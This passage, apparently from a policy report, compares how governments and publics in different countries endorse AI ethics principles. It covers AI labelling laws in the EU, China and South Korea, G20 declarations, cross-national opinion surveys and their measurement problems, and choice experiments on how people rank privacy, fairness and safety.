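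Probasco and Curlee nevertheless conclude that the differences "do not represent substantial disagreements". This seems right, because most of the differences are in what each document includes. Canada's AI directive does not mention discrimination, for example, but the country's human rights law already forbids it. Similarly, the Japanese government does not appear to object to people speaking with a competent human.

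The documents also differ in kind. Australia's principles are a voluntary framework of a few pages, Canada's directive binds federal agencies, and the British guidance explains a data protection law in detail. Britain is alone in several respects partly because its officials wrote more. Probasco and Curlee acknowledge that this makes the comparison imperfect.

The study probably understates disagreement worldwide, because all five countries are rich democracies that follow the OECD's principles, and four of them are mainly English-speaking. But their similarity makes the differences between them more informative. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom have similar legal traditions and still produced different definitions, so if Chinese and European definitions differed, that alone would not show that culture was the cause.

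Probasco and Curlee worried most about what would happen when governments built detailed regulations on slightly different definitions. They recommended settling the differences while countries could still change their minds. Since then, several governments have turned one of the six principles into binding law.

### One principle in three laws

The OECD's transparency principle includes a duty to make people "aware of their interactions with AI systems". The EU and South Korea have endorsed this principle directly, and China endorsed it through the G20. All three now have laws that require companies to disclose their use of AI or label its output.

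| | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 50 | Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content | AI Basic Act, Article 31 |
| Who has to act | Makers of AI systems, and anyone who uses them professionally | AI services, platforms, app stores, and users who post AI content | Companies that develop AI or sell products and services that use it |
| What they must disclose | That a person is dealing with AI; a hidden mark in generated content; a visible notice on deepfakes and on some texts about public affairs | Visible labels on content that could confuse the public; hidden labels in the file that identify the service | That a product uses generative or high-impact AI; that content is AI-generated; a clear notice on realistic fakes |
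| Stated purpose | To prevent deception, fraud and manipulation, and protect trust in information | To promote the healthy development of AI and protect citizens' rights and the public interest | To protect people's rights and dignity, and improve quality of life and national competitiveness |
| Main exceptions | Obvious cases; minor editing; crime detection; texts for which an editor takes responsibility; a less intrusive notice for art and satire | A service may leave off the visible label if a user asks, but must keep a record | Obvious cases; a company's internal use; a less intrusive notice for art |
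| Applies from | 2 August 2026; for hidden marks from generators already on the market, 2 December 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |

The laws of the EU, China and South Korea agree closely on what disclosure means. All three require companies to tell people when AI has made something they might mistake for real. The EU and China also require marks that software can read, which South Korea accepts but does not require.

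Governments that sign the same principles differ much more in how they apply them. Suppose an estate agent uses an image generator to give a real flat a sunny view over a park, then posts the picture on social media. In the EU, the company that makes the generator must put a hidden mark in the picture, and the agent must tell viewers that it is artificial. In China, the generator adds both a visible and a hidden label, the agent must declare the picture when posting it, and the platform must check the file and label the post. In South Korea, the company behind the generator must label the picture, but the same law gives the agent no duty, because the agent only uses the company's product.

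Of China, the EU and South Korea, only China would impose a duty on a teenager who posts a faked picture of a celebrity for fun. The EU's law exempts people who use AI for personal purposes, and South Korea's covers only businesses.

The reasons for these labelling rules are harder to compare, because lawmakers tend to fill purpose clauses with aims that nobody opposes. The details of the laws are more informative. Suppose a comedian makes a fake video of a minister falling asleep in parliament. In the EU and South Korea, the video can carry a notice that does not spoil the joke. China's measures make no exception for satire. A comedian there could ask the service that generated the video for a copy without the visible label, but the service would have to keep a record of who received it for at least six months, and the hidden label would still identify the service. China's rules help viewers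 avoid being fooled, but they also help officials find out who made a video, which matters to a government that punishes political mockery. European lawmakers gave up some protection against deception for the sake of artistic freedom and the press.

The three governments share a rule for ordinary cases, such as the estate agent's sunny view, but disagree where disclosure conflicts with free expression. Similarly, the housing office's councillors supported transparency for different reasons and then disagreed about its limits.

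Culture does not explain the pattern well. If Confucian ideas about roles and harmony shaped these laws, South Korea's law should resemble China's, since both countries have a long Confucian tradition. But it treats art more like the EU's law does. South Korea and the EU's members are democracies with courts that can overrule the government, and Korean lawmakers could study European drafts while they wrote their own. Three laws are too few to separate these influences, but political systems and borrowing explain them at least as well as culture does.

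### What a signature is evidence of

How much a signature reveals depends on how likely a government would be to sign if it did not care about the principle. Suppose half of all governments care about transparency. If 95 per cent of those sign a declaration, and so do 85 per cent of the rest, the chance that a given signatory cares is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53, or 53 per cent.

That is barely higher than the 50 per cent one would have guessed without looking. Suppose instead that a text imposes real costs, so that 60 per cent of the governments that care sign it and only 10 per cent of the others do. The chance rises to

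0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 0.86, or 86 per cent.

The percentages are invented, but the New Delhi declaration is clearly nearer to the first case. So is the G20's 2023 promise to promote international cooperation and "further discussions" on governing AI. A government can keep a promise to hold discussions by attending meetings, and the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave full marks to all twenty members it assessed, including Russia, China and the United States.

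Governments can also endorse the same words but interpret them in incompatible ways. The principles that the G20 welcomed in 2019 commit those who build and run AI to respect "democratic values". China's government, which calls its one-party system a democracy, accepted the phrase. Governments had therefore already put democratic values into a global list of AI principles, without agreeing on what democracy is, when Probasco and Curlee suggested that doing so might be asking too much.

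The United States and China wanted quite different things from the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which the G20's ministers agreed on at a meeting in North Carolina in September 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), the principles call on countries to invest in basic research, help bring discoveries to market and enable "trusted technology adoption". IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that they also recommend relying on existing rules for each industry where possible. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that countries could apply them "within any legal system". According to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, argued at the same meeting for a global system of AI governance,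 with the United Nations as the main channel for setting standards.

Diplomatic agreements can still have effects. The OECD reports that both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty adopted its definition of an "AI system", so two binding texts took their meaning of at least one basic term from a voluntary one. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) in Cambridge argues that the G20 has deliberately kept its work on AI apart from its members' other rivalries, and that successive presidencies since China's in 2016 have built on one another's work. If that is correct, repeated signing may slowly produce the habits of cooperation that Rawls thought could turn a truce into a consensus. Signing would then do more to create shared values than to show that they already exist.

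Britain is now attempting a more demanding agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants the G20 to agree on during its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
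- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed standards before the G20's summit in Miami in December. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on coverage in Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces an AI law.

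Governments could easily sign the first and last guardrails, since hardly anyone favours AI that does harm or ignores what people want, and they could still disagree about what counts as a good purpose or a bad actor. Independent checks would be harder to accept, because a government that let outside experts test its leading company's unreleased models would risk exposing commercial and military secrets. Signing up to those checks would therefore be much stronger evidence of a government's priorities than an endorsement in New Delhi was.

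## Whether the public in different countries endorses the same principles

Ministers and diplomats negotiate principles for AI, and few citizens read them, so researchers have asked people in dozens of countries what they want from AI. Large majorities almost everywhere say the principles matter. People disagree much more about whether AI already meets them.

### Two surveys by the same team

Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey led two of the broadest surveys, both in partnership with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. One of them, the University of Queensland's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), surveyed over 17,000 people in 17 countries, about 1,000 in each. Ninety-seven per cent considered the principles of trustworthy AI, and the practices behind them, important for trust.

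An average of 97 per cent across 17 countries leaves little room for disagreement between them. Their shortfalls from 100 per cent add up to 51 points. A country below 90 per cent would account for more than ten of those points, so at most five countries can have been below 90.

The respondents were less keen on legislation. Seventy-one per cent thought that AI needs regulation, and India was the only country without a majority for it. Some people evidently want AI to be fair and safe without wanting the state to enforce this.

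For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Eighty-three per cent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance mechanisms were in place. These are practices that show a system is being used responsibly, such as monitoring its reliability, keeping a human in charge, training staff, following international standards or hiring an outside auditor. The share ranged from 69 per cent in Japan to 89 per cent in Türkiye and Nigeria.

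The 97 and 83 per cent figures come from different questions, so the gap between them is not a fall in support. The first question was about how important the principles are, while the second was about whether mechanisms such as audits would make people more willing to trust AI. A patient who already trusts her hospital's diagnostic program completely and another who has decided never to trust any program may both consider safety very important, but an audit would not make either of them more willing to trust. They would count towards the 97 per cent but not the 83. The examples of mechanisms in the later report's summary also cover oversight and accountability but not privacy or fairness. The later survey covers 30 more countries as well. When Gillespie and Lockey's team compared answers from the same 17 countries in 2022 and 2024, assurance mechanisms had become more important as a basis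 for trust in all of them.

Percentages like these also depend on which answers researchers count as a yes. Gillespie and colleagues report that 72 per cent of people accept the use of AI, but more than half of those accept it only "moderately". A stricter cut-off would lower the figures for principles and mechanisms too.

### Agreeing on a standard but not on whether AI meets it

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks a yearly survey by the market research company Ipsos, which asks people whether they agree with statements about AI. One of them is "Products and services using artificial intelligence should have to disclose that use." According to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, 79 per cent agreed in 2025, about half of them strongly. In 2026 Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries, and 80 per cent agreed, with national figures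 ranging from 68 per cent in Japan to 91 per cent in Indonesia.

Another survey, by the media-monitoring firm Meltwater and the pollster YouGov, had a similar result. Angelo reports in *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds* that 86 per cent of 9,869 adults wanted brands to disclose content made with generative AI. The survey covered only seven countries, all rich.

People can support disclosure as a standard whatever they think of current AI. Ipsos also asks what people believe about AI, for instance whether they trust it "to not discriminate or show bias toward any group". In 2026 the share who did ranged from 33 per cent in Sweden to 80 per cent in India and China.

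The table compares two questions about standards with two about beliefs. The last column uses odds, meaning the number of people who agree for each person who does not. In Indonesia, about ten people supported disclosure for each one who did not, compared with about two in Japan, so the odds were nearly five times as high in Indonesia.

| Question | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points | Highest odds ÷ lowest odds |
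|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would assurance mechanisms make you more willing to trust AI? (2025) | Japan, 69% | Türkiye and Nigeria, 89% | 20 | 3.6 |
| Should AI products have to disclose that they use AI? (2026) | Japan, 68% | Indonesia, 91% | 23 | 4.8 |
| Do you trust AI not to discriminate? (2026) | Sweden, 33% | India and China, 80% | 47 | 8.1 |
| Are you willing to trust AI systems? (2025) | Finland, 25% | Nigeria, 79% | 54 | 11.3 |

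Countries differ more in their beliefs whether the differences are measured in percentages or odds, but the contrast looks smaller in odds. Odds have no upper limit, while percentages bunch together near the top because no country can be more than 20 points above an average of 80 per cent.

Disclosure and non-discrimination are also different principles, which could explain part of the contrast. A better test would compare what people want with what they believe about the same principles. The first of Gillespie and Lockey's surveys comes close. Across the 17 countries, 97 per cent of respondents considered the principles important and 63 per cent viewed AI systems as trustworthy, so at least 34 per cent considered the principles important without viewing AI systems as trustworthy.

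People who agree on the principles AI should follow may still judge actual AI systems differently because their experiences with them differ. In emerging economies, 66 per cent of people told Gillespie and colleagues that they had experienced or observed AI making things fairer, compared with 43 per cent in advanced economies.

People may also compare AI with different alternatives. In 2025, 54 per cent of people Ipsos surveyed trusted AI not to discriminate, but only 45 per cent trusted other people not to. Two people may both want fair loans but disagree about whether a computer would make lending fairer. One whose local loan officer favours his own relatives may expect it to, even if it is far from perfect, while one used to a scrupulous loan officer may expect it to be worse.

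Trust in government also varies by country. Stanford HAI reports that 81 per cent of Singaporeans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 per cent of Americans. A Singaporean who expects regulators to catch biased programs has a reason to think that the programs in use are unbiased. Across all countries, 48 per cent of respondents trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data.

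Attitudes to regulation have also stayed stable while beliefs about AI have changed. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people who viewed AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 per cent in the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, and the share who were worried about AI rose from 49 to 62 per cent. This suggests that people's standards for AI are at least partly independent of their mood about it.

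### What the answers cost

These surveys measure endorsement rather than priority, and endorsing transparency is especially cheap when someone else has to be transparent.

Over half of the employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues said that they avoid revealing when they use AI for their work and that they present its output as their own. Almost half admitted to breaking their employer's rules on AI and uploading sensitive company information, such as customer data, to public AI tools. Unless Ipsos surveyed very different people, many of those who want companies to disclose their use of AI conceal their own use at work.

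People who endorse these principles but do not always follow them are not necessarily hypocrites. A company that conceals a program from loan applicants has power over them, while an employee who conceals a chatbot from a manager may fear losing her job. But many people give up some transparency and privacy when they are inconvenient. If 80 per cent of people approve of a principle, that does not mean 80 per cent would accept a slower or more expensive service to uphold it.

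### Who answers an online survey

Gillespie and Lockey aimed for nationally representative samples in both surveys. In the later one, they matched the samples to national statistics on age, gender and region, with exceptions in a few countries. With about 1,000 people per country, the sampling error for a figure such as Japan's 69 per cent is roughly three points either way, far too little to explain the 20-point gap between Japan and Nigeria.

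A survey sample can match a country's population on age, gender and region and still leave out most of its poor people. Of the people Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, 51 per cent had been to university and only 2 per cent had no more than primary schooling, although the countries include India, Egypt and Nigeria. The survey was online, and Stanford HAI warns that its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated.

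To see how much this could matter, suppose that only 40 per cent of a country's adults can take an online survey, and that 89 per cent of those agree with a principle. If 70 per cent of the other adults would also agree, the national figure is

0.40 × 0.89 + 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 0.78, or 78 per cent.

If only 30 per cent of them would agree, it is 54 per cent. The online survey gives 89 per cent in both cases.

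In the survey, 54 per cent of people with high incomes thought that AI needs regulation, compared with 72 to 75 per cent of those with middle or low incomes. People with high incomes were also twice as likely as those with low incomes to trust AI. If the same pattern holds among people who are offline, the survey understates how many people in poorer countries want rules and overstates how many trust AI. Correcting for this would strengthen the case that the public everywhere wants safeguards, and would narrow the gap in trust between rich and poor countries.

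Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between emerging and advanced economies remain after they control for age and education, which makes it less likely that the gap is due entirely to educated young respondents. But these controls use only the answers of people who took the survey, so they cannot account for how a farmer without a smartphone would have answered. Graduates in Lagos may also differ from other Nigerians in ways that graduates in Helsinki do not differ from other Finns.

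### Whether the same answer means the same thing

People tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. In an American experiment that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described in 1981, 60 per cent of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57 per cent of a comparable group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. At least some of those people would have agreed with either statement.

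If this habit of agreeing is stronger in some countries than in others, it could create differences that have nothing to do with AI. Indonesia, which had the highest support for disclosure, is a good place to check. In 2025 fewer than half of Indonesian respondents agreed with another Ipsos statement, that AI products make them nervous. Anyone who agrees with everything would have agreed with that too, so such people made up less than half of the sample. Suppose they were exactly half, and that the 2026 sample was similar. Then 41 of the other 50 people in every 100 (82 per cent) would have had to support disclosure for total support to reach 91 per cent. Most Indonesians who considered the disclosure statement properly must therefore have agreed with it, although a milder habit of agreeing may have added some points to the total.

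Respondents in different countries also use rating scales differently. In 1995 Chuansheng Chen and colleagues reported that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the middle of a scale more often than students in the United States and Canada. The effect on a survey's results depends on how researchers count the middle answer. Gillespie and colleagues did not count the middle answer about trust, "neither willing nor unwilling", as trust, but they counted the middle answer about emotions, "moderately", as having the emotion. A country where people often choose the middle will therefore look both untrusting and worried. Japan does, with 28 per cent willing to trust AI and 70 per cent worried about it. But a preference for the middle should also have raised the share of Japanese respondents who were excited about AI, which was only 37 per cent. The Japanese therefore seem to have real reservations,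 though the scale may exaggerate them.

Translation adds a further problem. Gillespie and colleagues had one translator translate the English questions into each language and another translate them back, then compared the result with the original. This method catches obvious mistakes but can miss differences in meaning. For example, the Japanese word *puraibashī* comes from the English "privacy", and any competent translator would translate it back as "privacy", even if Japanese readers understood it differently. If Confucian, Buddhist and liberal ideas of privacy differ as much as some philosophers believe, people could give the same answer to a perfectly translated question and want different things.

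Statisticians call the property that a fair comparison needs **measurement invariance**. A set of questions has it if people with the same opinion tend to give the same answers, whichever country they live in. Thermometers in two cities can fail to be comparable in three ways, and so can questionnaires:

- One of the instruments measures humidity instead of temperature. In a survey, a group of questions about fairness might really measure respect for authority in one country.
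- One thermometer is in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, so a rise of one degree means different things. In a survey, the same change of opinion might shift answers a lot in one country and hardly at all in another.
- Both use Celsius, but one always reads three degrees too high. In a survey, people in one country might give higher ratings than equally convinced people elsewhere.

Researchers can compare national averages only if they have ruled out all three faults. If only the third is present, they can still study how opinions are related within each country, for example whether people who worry more about AI also trust it less.

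The usual check looks at how answers to several questions about the same attitude correlate in each country, so it cannot be done with a single question, such as the one on disclosure. One alternative is to have everybody rate the same fictional people. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues used this method in 2004 to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher, although Mexicans had just voted out a party that had ruled for 71 years. But the Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings to fictional citizens with little influence. After the researchers corrected for this, the Mexican respondents came out higher.

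A survey on AI could describe a bank that mentions in small print that a computer scores its applicants, and ask whether the bank has disclosed its use of AI. If most Indonesians said yes and most Japanese said no, the two groups would be supporting different rules when they agreed that companies should disclose their use of AI.

These differences in how readily people agree with statements, how they use rating scales and how they were sampled could easily reorder countries a few points apart, so a ranking of countries by support for disclosure is unreliable. The finding that most respondents in every country support disclosure is much more reliable. Even in Japan, more than two-thirds supported it, and the errors would have to be very large for the true share to be below half.

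### How Gallup wrote questions for more than 140 countries

The polling company Gallup faced several of these difficulties when it added AI to its 2026 World Poll, in partnership with Microsoft. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe how the company tested its draft questions in November and December 2025. Local interviewers in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom asked 48 people, both AI users and non-users, how they understood each question and arrived at an answer.

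Most participants took "AI" to mean chatbots. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as the name for all AI tools, and participants often didn't count search tools, smart home devices or the predictive systems that businesses use as AI. A survey respondent who agrees that AI should be fair may therefore be thinking of an even-handed chatbot, and may never have considered the program that scores loan applications.

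Gallup first defined AI abstractly, as something that lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but this confused participants more than it helped them. The final version lists common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names AI tools that people in each country are likely to know. Gillespie and colleagues, by contrast, gave respondents a definition adapted from the OECD's, which begins with "machine-based systems that infer from the input they receive". They then described a particular use to most respondents, such as diagnosing disease or choosing whom to hire, which probably helped more than the definition did.

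Gallup's local examples make the question easier to understand, but people in different countries may then have different tools in mind when they answer. The final definition also emphasizes generative AI, so the answers will reveal little about how people view AI used in credit scoring or welfare decisions.

Gallup also asks people whether they have heard of AI, and skips the questions on use and attitudes for those who have not. This avoids collecting opinions that people invent on the spot. The percentages will therefore describe only people who have heard of AI, who may be a small and unusual group in some countries. Gallup still questions people who know of AI but do not use it, because many of them gave thoughtful replies in the test interviews.

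Participants gave their richest answers to a draft question about whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, and they refused to choose. One Indian woman described herself as 70 per cent hopeful and 30 per cent worried, and a British participant feared for people starting their careers but was not personally worried. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about several feelings, so that people can report both hope and worry. But people who like to agree can say yes to everything, and the answers do not show which feeling is stronger.

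The interviews covered four countries, with an average of 12 people in each. Lau and Nugroho say that Gallup will monitor whether its definition produces comparable answers in the other countries. The questions they describe are about awareness, use and feelings, so researchers who want to compare support for fairness or transparency would need to run their own test interviews, asking people what they think a fair or transparent system would do.

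## Whether people in different countries rank the principles alike

Opinion surveys let people call every principle very important, so researchers have also asked people in several countries to choose between AI systems that offer different things. In these experiments, people in China tend to give less weight to privacy and safety than people in Germany, Britain or Australia. But most of the disagreement is between people in the same country.

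### How choices reveal priorities

A discrete choice experiment infers what people value from repeated choices between options with different features. Suppose a patient is choosing between two diagnostic programs. Both are fair and save energy, but one protects her data better and the other explains its decisions. Her choice alone is weak evidence of what she values, because she may have picked on a whim. But if hundreds of people make many such choices, and researchers shuffle the features at random, the features people care about will appear more often in the programs they pick.

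To turn choices into numbers, researchers usually use the logit model. It gives each principle a weight, and the value *V* of a program is the sum of the weights of the principles it offers. The probability that someone picks program A over program B is

*P*(A) = exp(*V*<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(*V*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*V*<sub>B</sub>)]

where exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power *x*. A computer then searches for the weights that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

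Anything the two programs share cancels out, so only the difference between their values matters. With no difference, each program has a 50 per cent chance. A difference of 0.1 raises the chance of the better one to 52.5 per cent, a difference of 1 to 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 to 88 per cent. For small differences, dividing the difference by four gives roughly the change in probability.

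### Eleven principles in four countries

Carroll and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 246 Americans, 228 Germans, 205 Chinese and 150 Australians. Each participant imagined doing one of three things with the help of AI: getting a medical diagnosis, applying for a bank loan or taking a course. They then made 11 choices between two AI systems, each offering four principles drawn at random from the list of eleven. Short descriptions explained the principles. Responsibility, for example, meant that the developers accept legal liability for malfunctions and have a policy that supports whistle-blowers.

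Across all 9,119 choices, privacy had the largest weight (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176), transparency (0.155), trust (0.150), non-maleficence (0.144) and responsibility (0.124). Dignity, beneficence, and freedom and autonomy had weights between 0.05 and 0.08. Sustainability was statistically indistinguishable from solidarity, whose weight was set to zero. Privacy was only fifth in Jobin and colleagues' count of the guidelines that mention each principle.

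The table gives the weights by country for the five leading principles.

| Principle | United States | Germany | Australia | China, as printed | China, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.264 | 0.229 | 0.372 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.232 | 0.223 | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.098 |
| Transparency | 0.148 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| Trust | 0.265 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
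| Non-maleficence | 0.094 | 0.196 | 0.361 | 0.039 | 0.008 |

The table has two columns for China because the printed weights seem to contain an arithmetic error. Each country's weight should equal the four-country average plus that country's difference from it. Germany's privacy weight is 0.008 below the average and Australia's is 0.135 above it, and both imply an average of 0.237. China's is 0.153 below the average, so it should be 0.084. The printed figure, 0.076, is the German weight minus 0.153. The same pattern holds, within rounding, for all eleven principles. The last column adds the Chinese differences to the correct average, and the American column is calculated the same way.

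The main result holds after the correction. Chinese participants put significantly less weight than average on privacy and non-maleficence, and also on fairness, trust, responsibility, and freedom and autonomy. Australians put significantly more weight on privacy and non-maleficence. Americans differed from the average only in giving more weight to trust, and Germans did not differ significantly on any principle. But in China the correction moves privacy from fifth place to third and leaves non-maleficence with almost no weight.

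### How large the differences are

Suppose two systems offer the same three principles, and one adds privacy while the other adds transparency. For Australians, the difference in value is 0.372 − 0.216 = 0.156, so the chance that an Australian picks the system with privacy is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.156)) ≈ 0.54, or 54 per cent.

For Chinese participants, the printed weights give 49 per cent and the recalculated weights give just under 50. Privacy ranks above transparency in Australia and about equal to it in China, but a designer who knew only a customer's nationality could hardly predict which system they would choose.

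A difference this small can still be statistically significant. If Chinese people gave privacy the same weight as everyone else, a gap of 0.153 or more would turn up by chance in fewer than one study in a thousand. Divided by four, however, the gap comes to less than four percentage points. With thousands of choices to analyze, researchers can detect differences that matter little in practice.

Some of the country results may be flukes. Of the 44 comparisons (eleven principles in four countries), nine were significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and about two would be expected to pass it by chance. The low Chinese weights on privacy and non-maleficence and the high Australian weight on non-maleficence are much too extreme to dismiss as flukes, but the high American weight on trust only just passed the threshold.

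Small differences between countries can also add up. Suppose people choose between two AI systems, one offering the four principles that Australians weigh most heavily (privacy, non-maleficence, transparency and responsibility) and the other offering the four they weigh least (dignity, freedom, sustainability and solidarity). The weights imply that 71 per cent of Australians would pick the first system, compared with 54 per cent of Chinese participants. That gap of 17 percentage points might well matter to a company selling in both countries.

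The weights predict individual choices badly, though. The model gives the options participants actually picked a geometric average probability of 50.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The usual measure of fit, which runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for perfect prediction, is 0.027. The average weights can still be right, but they account for very little of what people chose. Participants with opposite priorities cancel out in an average, some people click without reading, and careful readers may have no strong preference between two lists of good things.

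### Why weights are hard to compare across countries

A weight depends on how consistently people choose as well as on how much they care. If Chinese and Australian participants had identical priorities but half of the Chinese participants chose at random, all the Chinese weights would be about half the Australian ones. Statisticians call this a difference in scale. Carroll and colleagues found that a single set of weights did not fit all four countries, but their test does not separate a difference in scale from a difference in priorities.

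Random clicking would lower all the weights by a similar proportion, which allows a rough check. The recalculated Chinese weights on fairness, trust, responsibility, beneficence and dignity are all around half of the four-country average, but the weight on privacy is about a third of the average and the weight on non-maleficence about a twentieth. Less consistent choices could therefore explain a good part of the Chinese results, but probably not the very low weight on non-maleficence.

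Translation might explain that. The German heading for non-maleficence was *Kein Schaden*, "no harm", while the Chinese heading, *wu eyi*, means "no malice". The descriptions mentioned safety and unintended harm in every language, but a participant who mostly read the Chinese headings would have seen a promise of good intentions, which would do little to reassure a patient worried about a wrong diagnosis.

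The Chinese participants also came from a different survey platform than all the other participants and were nearly ten years younger on average than the Americans. Any difference between the platforms' users would look like a difference between countries.

### Whether country matters more than setting or outlook

The situation participants imagined changed their priorities in sensible ways. Those who imagined a medical diagnosis gave non-maleficence 0.150 more weight than average. Those who imagined applying for a loan gave it 0.093 less than average and put fairness first. Those who imagined taking a course gave less weight than average to fairness, non-maleficence and transparency.

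The weight people gave some principles varied more by country, and others more by setting. For non-maleficence, the gap was 0.35 between Australia and China and 0.24 between medicine and finance. Privacy also varied more by country. Fairness varied more by setting, with a gap of 0.19 between finance and education, compared with 0.13 between the United States and China.

Carroll and colleagues also used a computer to group participants by their choices, ignoring country and setting. Four groups fit the data best. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the logit formula to each group's weights.

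| Group | Share of participants | Largest weights | Would pick privacy over transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy 1.57, trust 0.53 | 76% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Fairness 0.59, transparency 0.42 | 46% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility 0.10 | 50% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Non-maleficence 2.08, responsibility 0.71 | 59% |

The groups range from 46 to 76 per cent on a choice where Australia and China differ by four or five points. They also fit the data better. Adding country and setting to the model raises the average probability it gives to people's actual choices from 50.9 to 51.6 per cent, while sorting people into four groups raises it to 52.6. Carroll and colleagues chose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises a model for each extra number estimated. By that score, the model with country and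 setting does worse than one that ignores both. Comparing the groups with countries somewhat favours the groups, because the computer formed them to fit the choices.

Nearly half of the participants showed almost no preference among the principles. Carroll and colleagues call them "ethically disengaged" and suggest that they may trust institutions to oversee AI, since responsibility was the one principle they favoured. The label may be unfair to some of them, because every system on offer had only four principles. A person who considered all eleven essential would have had no reason to prefer one system to another, and their responses would have looked the same as those of a person who cared about none.

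Country helps predict who belongs to this group, which includes an estimated 64 per cent of the Chinese participants, 50 per cent of the Americans, 40 per cent of the Germans and 35 per cent of the Australians. It is still the largest group in all four countries, and each country has people in every group. The countries seem to differ more in how many people have a clear order of priorities than in which principle their people put first.

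### Experiments in other countries

Two larger comparisons help show whether the Chinese results were peculiar to one survey. In *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, Ehret (2022) showed 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India five pairs of algorithms each and asked which one in each pair should be banned. The algorithms differed in how they treated people and how they affected jobs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people would ban an algorithm.

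| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9* | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |
| Puts the respondent's own job at risk | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

Chinese respondents reacted much less than Germans to the misuse of data and to discrimination, but just as strongly to new jobs. Careless answers would have weakened the reaction to jobs too, so at least in this experiment the Chinese seem to have had different priorities. Ehret suggests that people in richer countries pay more attention to the ethics of AI relative to its economic effects. Chile fits this only in part, since Chileans minded discrimination about as much as the British did but did not react to the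 collection of data without consent. The samples averaged fewer than 200 people per country, and the Indian one was mostly young, educated men from cities, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. In December 2025, participants compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI, some meant to promote innovation and others to protect public safety. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, whether the AI was for workplaces, policing or warfare. This preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. People in China also leaned towards safety, but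 the difference could have been due to chance.

The Chinese participants' support for regulating AI was among the highest of the seven countries, and they clearly preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies. They supported regulation as firmly as the British participants did, but were less inclined to put safety ahead of innovation.

The two experiments used different survey panels and questions from those of Carroll and colleagues, so Chinese respondents probably do give privacy and safety less priority. The cause is less clear. Indians showed a similar pattern in both experiments, so Confucian culture is unlikely to be the cause. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries with large AI industries and further to catch up economically may hope technology will bring growth. This explanation fits China and India, but South Africans, who are poorer than the Chinese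 on average, preferred safety more strongly.

Neither experiment asked people to rank the whole list of principles, and there seems to be no experiment like Carroll and colleagues' for Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Most of the closest studies concern health care. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies that used choice experiments, including seven from China, six from Australia and one that surveyed 362 clinicians in Ghana. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses of AI that the studies covered. Carroll and colleagues did not include effectiveness, so their results show that privacy leads among ethical principles, but they do not show that patients would accept a less accurate diagnosis for more privacy.

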